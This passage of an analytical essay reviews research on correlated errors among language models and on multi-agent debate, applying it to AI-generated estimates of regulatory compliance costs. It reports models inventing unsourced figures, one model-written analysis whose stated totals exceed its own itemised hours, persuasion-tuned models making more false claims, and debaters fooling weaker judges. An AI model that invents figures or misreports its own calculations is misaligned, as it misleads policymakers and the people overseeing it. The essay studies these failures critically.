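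The correlation differs on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasts. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, and the differences between their ratings and human ones had a correlation of about 0.65. At the low end, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found a correlation of 0.26 between models from different families on true and false statements, using verdicts read from the models' internal states. The last two columns of the table apply the formula to these values.

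| Task | Correlation of errors | Variance of an average of three | Equivalent number of independent estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi questions, one model asked repeatedly (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.91 | 0.94σ² | 1.1 |
| Yes-or-no forecasts (Spiro) | 0.77 | 0.85σ² | 1.2 |
| CV ratings (Kim and colleagues) | 0.65 | 0.77σ² | 1.3 |
| Fermi questions, different models (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.59 | 0.73σ² | 1.4 |
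| True or false statements, different families (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.26 | 0.51σ² | 2.0 |

So 0.8 is towards the high end for different models, and 0.6 is probably a better guess for cost estimates. At 0.6, three models give about as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

The 0.77 correlation among the models' forecasting errors is poor evidence that the models have the same misconceptions. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome, 1 for yes and 0 for no, from the forecast, so the three models' errors on each question all include the same outcome. If half the outcomes were yes and the forecasts were independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the errors would still have a correlation of 0.8. The 0.77 does indicate how little averaging the forecasts helps, since averaging can't remove the part of an outcome that no model could foresee.

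Multiple-choice tests are better evidence of that. In one set of results from 71 models, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.

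Even a low correlation between two models' errors can make them much more likely to accept the same false statement. If each model accepts 20 per cent of false statements and their errors are independent, both will accept the same one 4 per cent of the time. With the correlation of 0.26 that Gorbett and colleagues measured, the rate is 8.2 per cent by the formula in their paper.

In the Fermi experiment, averaging thirty answers from one model reduced the error by only 1.7 per cent in the median case, compared with a single answer. Independent and unbiased answers would have reduced it by 74 to 79 per cent. Combining five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6 per cent compared with repeated answers from the same models, but no combination did significantly better than the most accurate model. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and switched off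 extended reasoning, so the figures may not hold for the leading systems.

One of their findings suggests how several models could all overestimate hours. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, switching at about two million. On a separate set of 15 questions about the number of objects in a container, where the right answers ranged from 13 to 382, all 14 models tested overestimated on average. Burden hours per firm are also small numbers. If the same bias affected Claude and Grok, they would have given high figures even for a rule whose official estimate was right. This is a guess, since nobody has tested the bias on burden hours, and ChatGPT's lower answers are evidence against a bias of equal size in every model.

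Groups of models can be useful when there is a record to learn from. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) combined probability forecasts from 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and scored them by the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. On 94 questions whose outcomes were too recent to be in any model's training data, a plain average scored 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from answering "50 per cent" every time. A weighted combination scored 0.241 and beat every individual model. Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a higher probability from one of those models lowered the combined forecast. Douven learned the weights from 160 earlier questions with known outcomes, and no such record exists for compliance costs.

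### Later estimates by the same method

Rinehart later applied the method to bills for which he had no official estimate of the cost to private firms. In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (June 2025), he asked leading models about the RAISE Act, then a state bill that would require developers of the most advanced AI models to write safety plans and undergo audits. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year.

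He took the wide range as a sign of how unpredictable the law could be. In March he had taken the models' supposed agreement as a sign that official estimates were too low, although their answers on the federal rule differed by a factor of four. The first-year estimates for the RAISE Act differ by less, a factor of 2.6. A wide range could result from unclear law or from unreliable models. Asking the same models about a familiar rule with a well-documented burden would help distinguish between these explanations.

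*New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, a document that Claude generated and a user published, appears to be one of the answers that range is based on, since its highest figure for later years is also 1,600 hours. It lists eight duties and the hours for each.

| | Sum of the eight duties | Total stated in the document |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,900–2,600 | 2,100–2,800 |
| Each later year | 800–1,115 | 1,200–1,600 |

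Where the document divides a duty into smaller tasks, the hours for the tasks add up correctly. Only the grand totals are wrong, and for later years even the lowest stated total is higher than the largest possible sum. The hours listed in the document don't support the 1,600-hour figure. The model appears to have generated the totals without adding up the list.

By September, Rinehart was describing the March results more cautiously, writing in *The Hidden Price Tag of California’s AI Oversight Bill* (2025) that the models were usually close to official figures for the first year and much higher only for later years. That is accurate for ChatGPT's estimates, but not for Claude's and Grok's estimates of the risk assessment. The new article concerns AB 1018, a California bill on automated systems that make important decisions about people. For it, he added Gemini and wrote a script that gave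 the models different roles, varying the firm's industry, resources, legal team and familiarity with the law.

The roles address one weakness of the March test, but the models still disagreed. Gemini's estimated hours were less than half of ChatGPT's and a small fraction of Claude's. Grok estimated that the bill would cost firms that use such systems more than firms that develop them, while the other three estimated the opposite. Gemini gave no hours for the outside audits due to start in 2030 because the time was "highly variable", a rare abstention in these tests.

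Rinehart also let each model choose its own hourly wages, which hid some of the differences between their estimates. Gemini used $150 to $250 an hour, and Claude used about $85 to $110. Gemini's highest first-year cost for a developer was $105,000, and Claude's was $132,000, about a quarter more. Dividing each cost by the model's highest wage gives 420 hours for Gemini and 1,200 for Claude, nearly three times as many. Two cost estimates can therefore look similar because one combines a high wage with few hours and the other a low wage with many hours. Grok also made an error by using wages of $70 and $65 an hour in its calculation when its breakdown by occupation averages $79.50. Rinehart points out this mismatch and marks other calculation errors in the transcripts.

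The number of firms, the last part of the cost formula, also came partly from the models. They listed the types of business the bill would cover, from 19 types for Gemini to 92 for Claude. Rinehart matched these to broad industry statistics and warns that the result is sure to be too high.

Breaking an estimate into factors does not make it accurate if the factors are guesses. In one test, Fortuna and Bertalanič had models list the factors of a Fermi estimate and had a program multiply them. The arithmetic was correct, but the share of answers wrong by more than a hundredfold rose from 51.5 to 66.9 per cent.

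Public bodies are interested in the idea too. The OECD's *AI in regulatory design and delivery* suggests that AI can help estimate the burden of new rules and describes German work on using it to measure compliance costs. StateScoop, a news site about technology in state government, reported that California's Department of Finance had announced a pilot of generative AI for its analyses of more than a thousand bills and proposals a year, work that includes collecting fiscal information from the state bodies a bill affects. Using a model to gather figures from the responsible agencies is much safer than asking it to supply the figures itself, because a reader can still trace each one.

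### The missing comparison with real costs

No published study appears to compare a model's compliance estimate with what firms later spent. Trebbi and Zhang (2022), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, put past compliance spending at an average of 1.34 per cent of a firm's wage bill. But that figure covers all regulation, so it can't show whether 120 or 580 hours is closer for a risk assessment.

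A proper test would use rules whose burden someone has surveyed, such as the tax forms for which the IRS asks people how long the work takes. Several models would estimate the hours in several roles, and researchers would compare both their answers and the agency's original estimate with the survey. The survey results would have to be newer than the models' training text, or a model might repeat them. This mattered in Douven's forecasting study, where the average forecast of the small models had an error score 35.8 per cent worse than that of the large commercial ones across all 208 questions in the main set, but 8.9 per cent worse on the questions too recent for any model to have learned the outcome.

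## How debate between models rewards and spreads unsupported figures

The models in Rinehart's tests worked alone, whereas models in a debate read one another's figures. Suppose two instances of a model debate whether Nevada should adopt privacy rules like California's, and the one arguing against them gives an invented cost of "$11,340 per firm" for a risk assessment. The other instance can ask for a source, offer a different number, or accept the figure and argue that privacy is worth the money. Later turns may repeat the figure in a shorter form, and a summary may then present it as a finding of the debate.

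No published experiment appears to track a compliance cost through this whole process. Several experiments cover parts of it, using policy debates, logic puzzles, news stories and financial calculations.

### What a debater gains from a specific number

Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 policy debates among ten language models. Each debate had three rounds, and after every round both debaters privately rated their chance of winning. The judging guide ranked specific statistics as the strongest evidence.

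A debater can meet that standard with a real statistic or an invented one, and a judge who can't look anything up may give both the same credit. Whether invention helps then depends on how often someone exposes it. Let v be the amount by which an unsupported number raises a debater's chance of winning if it goes unexposed, c the amount by which it lowers that chance if someone exposes it, and q the probability of exposure. Stating the number helps on average when:

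(1 − q)v > qc, or q < v/(v + c)

If exposure loses a debater three times what an unsupported number would have gained, using the number still helps as long as exposure happens less than a quarter of the time. The same kind of incentive makes a single model guess on a test, but in a debate the penalty depends on the opponent and the judge. Nobody seems to have measured the gain, the loss or the chance of exposure for cost figures. The incentive can affect what a model writes only if the debaters see the judging guide or developers train them on the results of judged debates.

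Prasad and Nguyen measured how confident the debaters were of winning. Only one side can win, so the two sides' estimates of their chances should average 50 per cent. They averaged 72.9 per cent at the start and 83.3 per cent by the end. In 37 of the 60 debates (61.7 per cent), both sides claimed at least a 75 per cent chance of winning.

When models debated identical copies of themselves, their average confidence still rose from 64.1 to 75.2 per cent, so underestimating weaker-looking opponents does not fully explain the increase. Even when the researchers told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50 per cent, average confidence rose from 50.0 to 57.1 per cent. The average should have stayed the same, because reading the other side's case should make some debaters less confident and others more so.

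The study measured how confident debaters were of winning, not whether their figures were true. A debater could expect to win with a statistic that has no source, or to lose with a sound one. Still, the results suggest that a debater's confidence is a poor reason to believe its evidence.

### Persuasive answers contain more claims, and more false ones

Experiments in which models tried to persuade people provide better evidence on accuracy. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models argue for positions on 707 political issues in conversations with nearly 77,000 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

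The researchers gave the models one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.77, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99, so its strength is very uncertain.

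More claims also meant a larger share of false ones. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62 per cent were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, of which 78 per cent were accurate. That is nine or ten inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about two at most. A model with web search rated the claims, and its scores on a sample correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

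Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. Such a system would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16 per cent in the average condition. The number of inaccurate claims per conversation would rise from about 0.9 to 6.8.

The false claims themselves do not seem to have persuaded people. In one test, the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information. It made slightly more inaccurate claims than it did under the ordinary instruction to use facts, but it was no more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The inaccuracies look like a by-product of making so many claims. If the same holds in debates, a rule that rewards statistics could increase the number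 of invented ones even if nobody prefers false statistics to true ones.

One part of the study comes close to testing such a reward. The researchers trained a second model to predict how persuasive a reply would be, generated at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. For the open models they had trained themselves, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and added 1.15 claims per conversation, while the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. The fall is small, but it came simply from choosing persuasive replies. Training for persuasion does not always make a model less accurate, however. Training on examples of persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points and hardly changed persuasion.

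Unlike in a debate, the listeners in these conversations were members of the public, and no opponent was there to object. The researchers counted checkable claims of every kind, not just numbers, and rated their accuracy rather than whether they had sources. No published study appears to count unsupported numbers in the transcripts of debates between models, or to compare the count under different judging rules. The link between rewarding statistics and inventing them is therefore an inference. It is plausible because models already produce figures without sources when nobody is judging them, but the size of the effect is unknown.

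### When other participants adopt the figure

An opponent has little reason to agree with the Nevada figure, but may still use it. Arguing that "even at $11,340 per firm, the rule is worth having" is a sensible way to avoid a dispute over the number. But the number then appears in both sides' arguments, and a reader can easily assume that both sides accept it.

In a debate that aims at agreement, models adopt each other's figures more directly. Estornell and Liu gave an early theoretical account of this in 2024. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) reports their finding that debates among similar models can settle on a shared majority view. An instance can then become far too sure of a figure if it counts messages from copies of one model as independent evidence. Suppose it starts undecided between two figures, and treats each message in favour of one as twice as likely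 if that figure is right. Five independent messages multiply the odds by 2⁵, which gives 32 to 1, or 97 per cent. If all five come from copies that share a mistake, together they are worth only about one message, and the odds should be 2 to 1, or 67 per cent.

Later experiments show how hard it is for a group to leave a wrong majority view. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave teams of models logic puzzles about characters who always tell the truth, always lie or may do either. The models discussed the characters one at a time to work out each one's role. A model that began a round in a correct majority stayed correct in over 97 per cent of cases. When it began in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself 34.4 per cent of the time and GPT-5-mini 30.0 per cent. In one team, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 3.6 per cent of the time.

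Wu and colleagues also asked why models change their answers. They had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rate how sound each argument was. Models that followed highly rated arguments reached the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time, while those that didn't were mostly below 55 per cent. The result is encouraging but not very surprising, since a sound argument about a logic puzzle nearly always leads to the right answer, but an argument about a rule's cost can be logical and still start from an invented wage.

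Financial questions are closer to cost estimates. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran 7,300 debates in which groups of open models answered questions with known answers, on subjects from medicine to programming. For six sets of questions, they recorded whether the majority was right at the start and whether the group was right at the end. The table shows how often groups went from right to wrong and from wrong to right, calculated from their counts.

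| Questions | Wrong majorities that ended right | Right majorities that ended wrong | Correct minorities that prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial calculations | 20% | 5% | 27% |
| Medicine | 61% | 5% | 18% |
| Ethics | 11% | 17% | 6% |
| All six sets | 34% | 9% | 30% |

On the financial questions, debate moved more majorities from a wrong answer to the right one than the reverse, but four out of five majorities that started wrong stayed wrong. Even when some participants started with the correct number, the group usually ended up with a different one.

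Pitre and colleagues put much of the blame for failed debates on premature consensus, meaning that the group agrees before checking the evidence. They found it in 59.6 per cent of the 3,211 failed debates they analysed, but their data don't clearly show that early agreement causes wrong answers.

The labelling of failed debates assumed that there was a failure. In a separate set of 304 debates, a model annotated the debates without access to the outcomes. It found premature consensus in 134, split almost evenly between debates that ended with right and wrong answers. The counts in the table are firmer evidence because they depend only on the answers.

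An invented figure can also replace an "I don't know". In 92 of 299 debates, a model instance abstained at some point and then either abstained again or copied another's answer without engaging with the evidence for it. Pitre and colleagues do not report the two outcomes separately, so the number of copied answers is unknown. Increasing the group from three participants to seven did not significantly reduce wrong answers, and it led to more failures after an abstention and more cases in which the group overrode a correct minority.

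Models don't always converge, however. Qian had groups of two or three recent models discuss 50 opinion questions and told them to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Under friendly instructions, the models reported strong agreement with the previous argument in 71 to 96 per cent of replies, compared with 10 to 19 per cent under hostile ones. Yet in 92 to 97 per cent of comparisons, a participant ended with the same option it had chosen before the discussion. Friendly agreement with a cost figure may therefore reflect only the instructions the models were given. Opinion questions have no right answer, so the study can't show whether the models should have changed their answers more often.

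### How a figure loses its caveats

When models discuss a figure, they can lose details such as its date, unit and scenario. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, measured how facts were lost in discussions of 1,044 issues from news articles and 710 ethical dilemmas. They split the background to each issue into short factual statements, and marked a fact as critical if leaving it out could change someone's judgement. Each model instance received some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no. After every round, a model checked which facts still appeared in the responses.

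The table gives the results for the news issues when every instance could read all the others' responses.

| Critical facts mentioned by at least one instance | Before discussion | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 65.9% | 43.5% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 99.9% | 84.9% | 72.7% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 99.8% | 92.4% | 80.0% | 71.5% |

GPT-4.1 lost even more, 72 per cent, when each instance could read only some of the others. The two newer models lost much less, between 22 and 38 per cent across all the arrangements and both kinds of issue.

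Some of this loss is ordinary brevity, since the models kept critical facts more often than minor ones, as a competent person would. A fact missing from the third round is still in the transcript of the first, so anyone who reads the whole debate can recover it. The loss was even larger when Wan and colleagues counted all the facts, so it doesn't depend on the label "critical", which human annotators agreed with only about 77 per cent of the time.

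Even the smaller losses matter for a cost figure. The $207 million estimate for California's risk assessments has three qualifications: it is a first-year cost, it averages three scenarios, and it applies to the rules as proposed in 2024. If each qualification independently survives three rounds at Gemini 3's rate of 64.8 per cent, the chance that all three survive is 0.648³, or 27 per cent. Facts about the same number probably survive or disappear together, so the chance may well be higher. Wan and colleagues did not examine whether figures outlast their caveats. In one of their examples, a discussion of universal basic income, concrete evidence disappeared along with the conditions, leaving only general claims. Discussion can evidently remove a number altogether, whether it is grounded or invented.

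The instances also moved towards agreement as the facts disappeared, and their final positions still reflected the views the underlying model tends to favour. That may explain why these results appear to conflict with Qian's. Wan and colleagues assigned the starting positions, so an instance could drift back to the model's usual view, whereas Qian's participants started from opinions they had generated themselves. In either case, agreement at the end of a discussion is a poor measure of how well the participants weighed the evidence. A single instance that the researchers had made malicious could also introduce misinformation into the discussion.

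The final summary can also leave out objections. In most of the debates that Pitre and colleagues ran, if the group had not agreed, a moderator chose the answer using only the participants' final answers and explanations. If someone asked in the first round for the source of the $11,340 and nobody mentioned it again, such a moderator would not know about the objection. A summary that draws on the whole transcript avoids this problem if it includes the objections.

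### When an opponent exposes a false figure

Supporters of debate argue that it should work against invented figures because an opponent has the motive and opportunity to attack them. There is good evidence that models can correct one another. On the smallest puzzles used by Wu and colleagues, the average participant solved 35 per cent before the debate and 77 per cent after it. The group's score rose even more, from 17 to 69 per cent, but that comparison slightly overstates the benefit of debate because a group without a majority view had no agreed answer at the start, while a stronger model could break ties at the end. On puzzles twice the size, the average participant still improved from 23 to 45 per cent.

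Unsupported assumptions and misreadings of the question were also among the easier errors to correct in the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, while a wrong approach that the whole group had accepted usually lasted until the end. This suggests that the best time to challenge an invented figure is when it first appears, before other arguments rest on it.

Access to evidence made the largest difference. On two sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents, searching documents and giving the results to the models (retrieval) cut the share of wrong final answers from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent. The medical debates, which used textbook retrieval, also suggest that evidence helps. Groups corrected 61 per cent of wrong majorities, but almost never because a participant had the right answer from the start. The correct answers presumably came from the textbooks or from further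 reasoning. Qian's review of earlier work reports that debates before a judge helped when the debaters could see a source text that the judge could not, and had mixed results otherwise.

An opponent who has the California assessment could use it to seriously challenge the Nevada figure. At the 120 hours that Behnke and colleagues estimated, $11,340 implies a wage of $94.50 an hour, far above their average of $56.40. At their wage, it implies about 201 hours. The debater would have to defend one of those inputs or admit that it has none. The calculation can't prove that the figure is invented, since a firm in Nevada might need 201 hours, but it gives others a specific wage and number of hours to check.

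An opponent without documents is in a weaker position to challenge "$11,340 per firm" because nothing in the debate contradicts it. In a puzzle, logic alone can expose a false statement because the puzzle contains everything needed to solve it. The opponent can still ask where the number came from, which is a fair and often sufficient objection, but it may instead invent a figure of its own. The judge then has to compare two precise numbers without evidence for either.

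Retrieval also has a limit. The questions in those experiments had findable answers, but no document contains the cost of a bill that nobody has assessed. A search that finds nothing is useful only if the debaters then withdraw the figure or label it as a guess.

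## Whether a judge catches a false figure

The judge of a debate usually sees the question, the two positions and the transcript. To reject "$11,340 per firm", it needs evidence that would look different if the figure were true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, makes this exact:

odds that the figure is right, after hearing it = odds before × (chance the debater would state it if right ÷ chance the debater would state it if wrong)

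If a debater would state the Nevada figure whether or not it was right, the fraction is 1 and the judge's odds should not change. To tell whether the figure is right, the judge needs a document to compare it with, inputs to multiply, or an objection specific enough to check.

### How often a confident falsehood wins

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested judges that had nothing to check the answers against. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw answers based on popular misconceptions. One instance of a model explained the correct answer in a neutral tone, and another argued forcefully for a false one. Neither could reply to the other. A third instance of the same model picked a winner and rated its own confidence from 1 to 5. Agarwal and Khanna repeated this with five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters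 and with word limits from 30 to 300.

Their simpler measure is the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer. The other gives more weight to confident verdicts:

confidence-weighted error rate = total confidence in wrong verdicts ÷ total confidence in all verdicts

Confidence here is the judge's rating divided by 5, multiplied by the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer. A rating of 4 and a probability of 0.92 give 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736. If a judge gets one of four questions wrong, with confidence of 0.736 on that question and 0.4 on each of the other three, its confidence-weighted error rate is 38 per cent. Swapping the two confidence levels lowers the rate to 15 per cent.

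Agarwal and Khanna chart their rates but give no overall percentage. Most of the models had their lowest weighted rate when answers were limited to 90 to 120 words. Most also had a higher rate on ordinary questions than on those written to trick a model. A judge that is equally unsure of every verdict gets the same weighted rate as one that gives the same verdicts with certainty, so a high rate isn't necessarily a sign of confident mistakes, though Agarwal and Khanna treat it as one.

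The experiment's design favours the falsehood, because only the false side was allowed to be persuasive and nobody could challenge it. On the other hand, many of the right answers may have been in the judge's training data, which is impossible for the cost of a rule that nobody has assessed. The experiment shows that a judge can prefer a confident falsehood to a plain truth, but not how often that would happen with cost figures.

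### Why an unsupported number looks credible

A false number can seem more credible when it comes with a description of a method. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace message thread in which four sources disagreed about a quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. Each model then gave its own estimate. In some threads, the source that disagreed with the rest described a sensible method and reported valid statistics. In others, it described the same method but reported statistics that could not be right, such as a 95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400 customers. If about 75 per cent of customers stay, that interval should be about 3.5 points wide.

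When the models reviewed this claim by itself, they identified the flaw in 95 to 100 per cent of cases. To see what they did in the thread, Pradhan and Goley measured how far each estimate moved towards the dissenting source:

weight = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) ÷ (dissenting source's figure − average of the other sources)

The weight is the share of the gap between the other sources' average and the dissenter's figure that the model moves towards the dissenter. If the other sources average 82 per cent, the dissenter says 49 and the model answers 60, the model has moved 22 of the 33 points, so the weight is 0.67. Across the three topics tested, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the dissenter an average weight of 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones. Across all six models, adding impossible statistics to the description of a method increased the weight about 74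 per cent as much as adding valid ones did.

Part of that result reflects missing knowledge, since the models rarely noticed the flaw in the marketing statistics even when they saw the claim alone. The customer-retention interval is a better test because the models clearly could detect its flaw. Yet the five models with visible reasoning questioned it in only 12 to 29 per cent of the threads, and they often endorsed the source anyway.

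Pradhan and Goley also tried telling the models to check the statistics, and in one version gave them a checklist of the exact faults to look for. They conclude that this made the models more sceptical in general without improving their judgement, though their figures are somewhat more encouraging than that conclusion.

| Weight given to the dissenting source | Impossible statistics: no checklist → checklist | Valid statistics: no checklist → checklist |
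|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |

The checklist widened the gap in weight between valid and impossible statistics in every model, most usefully in GPT-5.4. But it also made two models give more weight to impossible statistics. A real judge would not know in advance which faults to look for, and this kind of checklist would not help with the Nevada figure, because $11,340 is a possible cost.

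Repetition can also make a claim look better supported. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) showed judges news reports about invented people, so the judges had no prior knowledge to rely on.

| False claims accepted | One report | Three identical reports from different outlets | The same three, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
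| phi4 (14 billion parameters) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The increase from one report to three is statistically significant only for the two small models. The note also had no significant effect on those two, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, when given the note, either rejected each false claim or gave no verdict. All four models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so they were not detecting falsehood.

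News reports differ from turns in a debate, and a judge may discount a debater who repeats itself. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the false claims. A figure that both sides use is more like a claim reported by different outlets, because it seems to come from two sources. A judge like Gemini 2.5 Pro might handle such a figure well if the transcript recorded who stated it first.

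### Debates in which the debaters can cite sources

Judges do better when debaters have to show their evidence. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiments. Two models read a science-fiction story and defended different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story, but a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. For comparison, other judges heard from a single model, which was assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

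Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied a topic closer to public policy, using 121 claims about COVID-19 that researchers had checked against scientific papers. They gave GPT-4o reference sources to cite. The judges were 68 people, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. Each judge recorded an opinion before and after hearing a debate or a single adviser.

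| Correct verdicts | Without help | With a single adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, model as judge (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Story questions, person as judge (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| COVID-19 claims, person as judge (Rahman and colleagues) | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |

The story results are often quoted as 76 per cent with debate and 54 per cent without, as in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*. The 54 per cent is for judges with a single adviser, and judges with no help scored 48 per cent. A model that could read the story got 92.5 per cent right.

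When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, accuracy fell because the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Accuracy was highest when debaters could use only quotations and no arguments of their own. Despite the verification marks and instructions to trust only verified quotations, the judges sometimes trusted unverified ones. They also favoured longer arguments.

Khan and colleagues limit their conclusion to debates with verified evidence, since otherwise a debater could make up a different story to fit its answer. Their program checks only that a quotation exactly matches the source, so it can't show whether a number answers the question. If it were used on cost estimates, it would not verify "$11,340 per firm" as a quotation from the California assessment. But it would verify "$354 million" from the privacy agency's draft estimates, even if the debater failed to mention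 that this is an upper bound.

In the COVID-19 study, much of the benefit of debate came from protecting people who started out right. When a single adviser argued for a false answer, only 49 per cent of judges who had started with the true answer kept it. Among people with mainstream views, accuracy fell from 63 to 56 per cent after they heard an adviser and rose from 64 to 71 per cent after a debate. Among sceptics, the difference between debate and a single adviser was not statistically significant.

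Model judges reached 69.8 per cent accuracy after a debate, or 78.5 per cent when Rahman and colleagues gave them the profiles and beliefs of particular kinds of people. Since GPT-4o had sources in both formats, the study can't show how much the citations contributed. Even with sources, people were wrong about three times in ten on claims that published research can settle. Forecasts of a rule's cost don't have clearly right or wrong answers, but the test questions in the earlier experiments did, as Sandra Wachter, an Oxford researcher in ethics and law, objected in an interview with Quanta Magazine.

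### When arguments mislead the judge

If the judge can already see everything it needs, debate may add nothing or do harm. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported tests on programming tasks and visual puzzles in which a weaker model judged the work of stronger ones. The debaters chose their own positions, and the judge could rule that both were right or both wrong. In 11 of 16 conditions, the judge reached worse verdicts after a debate than after hearing advisers who argued without interacting. Its verdicts were equally good in 4 conditions and better after debate in 1. Judges that saw the proposed solutions but no arguments did as well or better in nearly every condition.

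Debate failed most when both debaters were wrong. On the programming tasks, with GPT-5-mini debating and GPT-5-nano judging, the judge was right in 11 per cent of these cases after a debate and in 62 per cent after hearing two separate advisers. Elasky and Nakasako attribute the difference to the judge concluding that one debater must be right after watching the two answer each other's objections. A judge could make the same mistake in a dispute over whether a rule costs $11,340 or $4,000 per firm if neither side has a source.

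Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, attribute debate's failures to what each form of debate rewards. A competitive debater is rewarded for convincing the judge and is penalized no more for a false statement than for a true one. Game theorists call this cheap talk. Chen and colleagues prove that such a debate can settle into a state where the messages don't depend on the truth, so the fraction in Bayes' rule is 1 and the judge learns nothing. This is a worst case, and they accept that competitive debate was informative in Khan and colleagues' experiments. In debates that aim at agreement, the participants instead drop disagreements that could have changed the verdict.

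They tested both forms on the task of finding errors in GPT-4's answers. They scored each method from 0 to 100, combining the share of faulty answers it caught with the share of flagged answers that were faulty, and giving more weight to the first. In all six pairings, competitive debate scored 2 to 57 points below the better of the two models working alone. The debaters misrepresented the task's requirements as evidence and made overconfident claims. Debate that aimed at agreement did better, but still scored below the better model in four pairings.

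A third form of debate, in which debaters verify quotations and concede the other side's correct points, beat competitive debate in every pairing. In repeated runs of four pairings, it scored 2 to 3 points above the better single model in three pairings and about 1.5 points below it in the fourth. The models are old by current standards, so the behaviour behind the losses matters more than their exact size.

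A later study, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), reported more favourable results for competitive debate. One model proposed a solution to a programming task or visual puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, debate clearly improved on a single adviser, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two.

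In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. The unsuccessful pairings met neither condition. In one of them, the judge had done its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of the correct verdicts reviewed when it worked without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent when it had one. The critic's first message produced almost all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

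Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the two conditions suggest that an opponent can expose a bad cost figure only if the judge checks the objection, even when the opponent has read the California assessment.

### When a judge can check only a few facts

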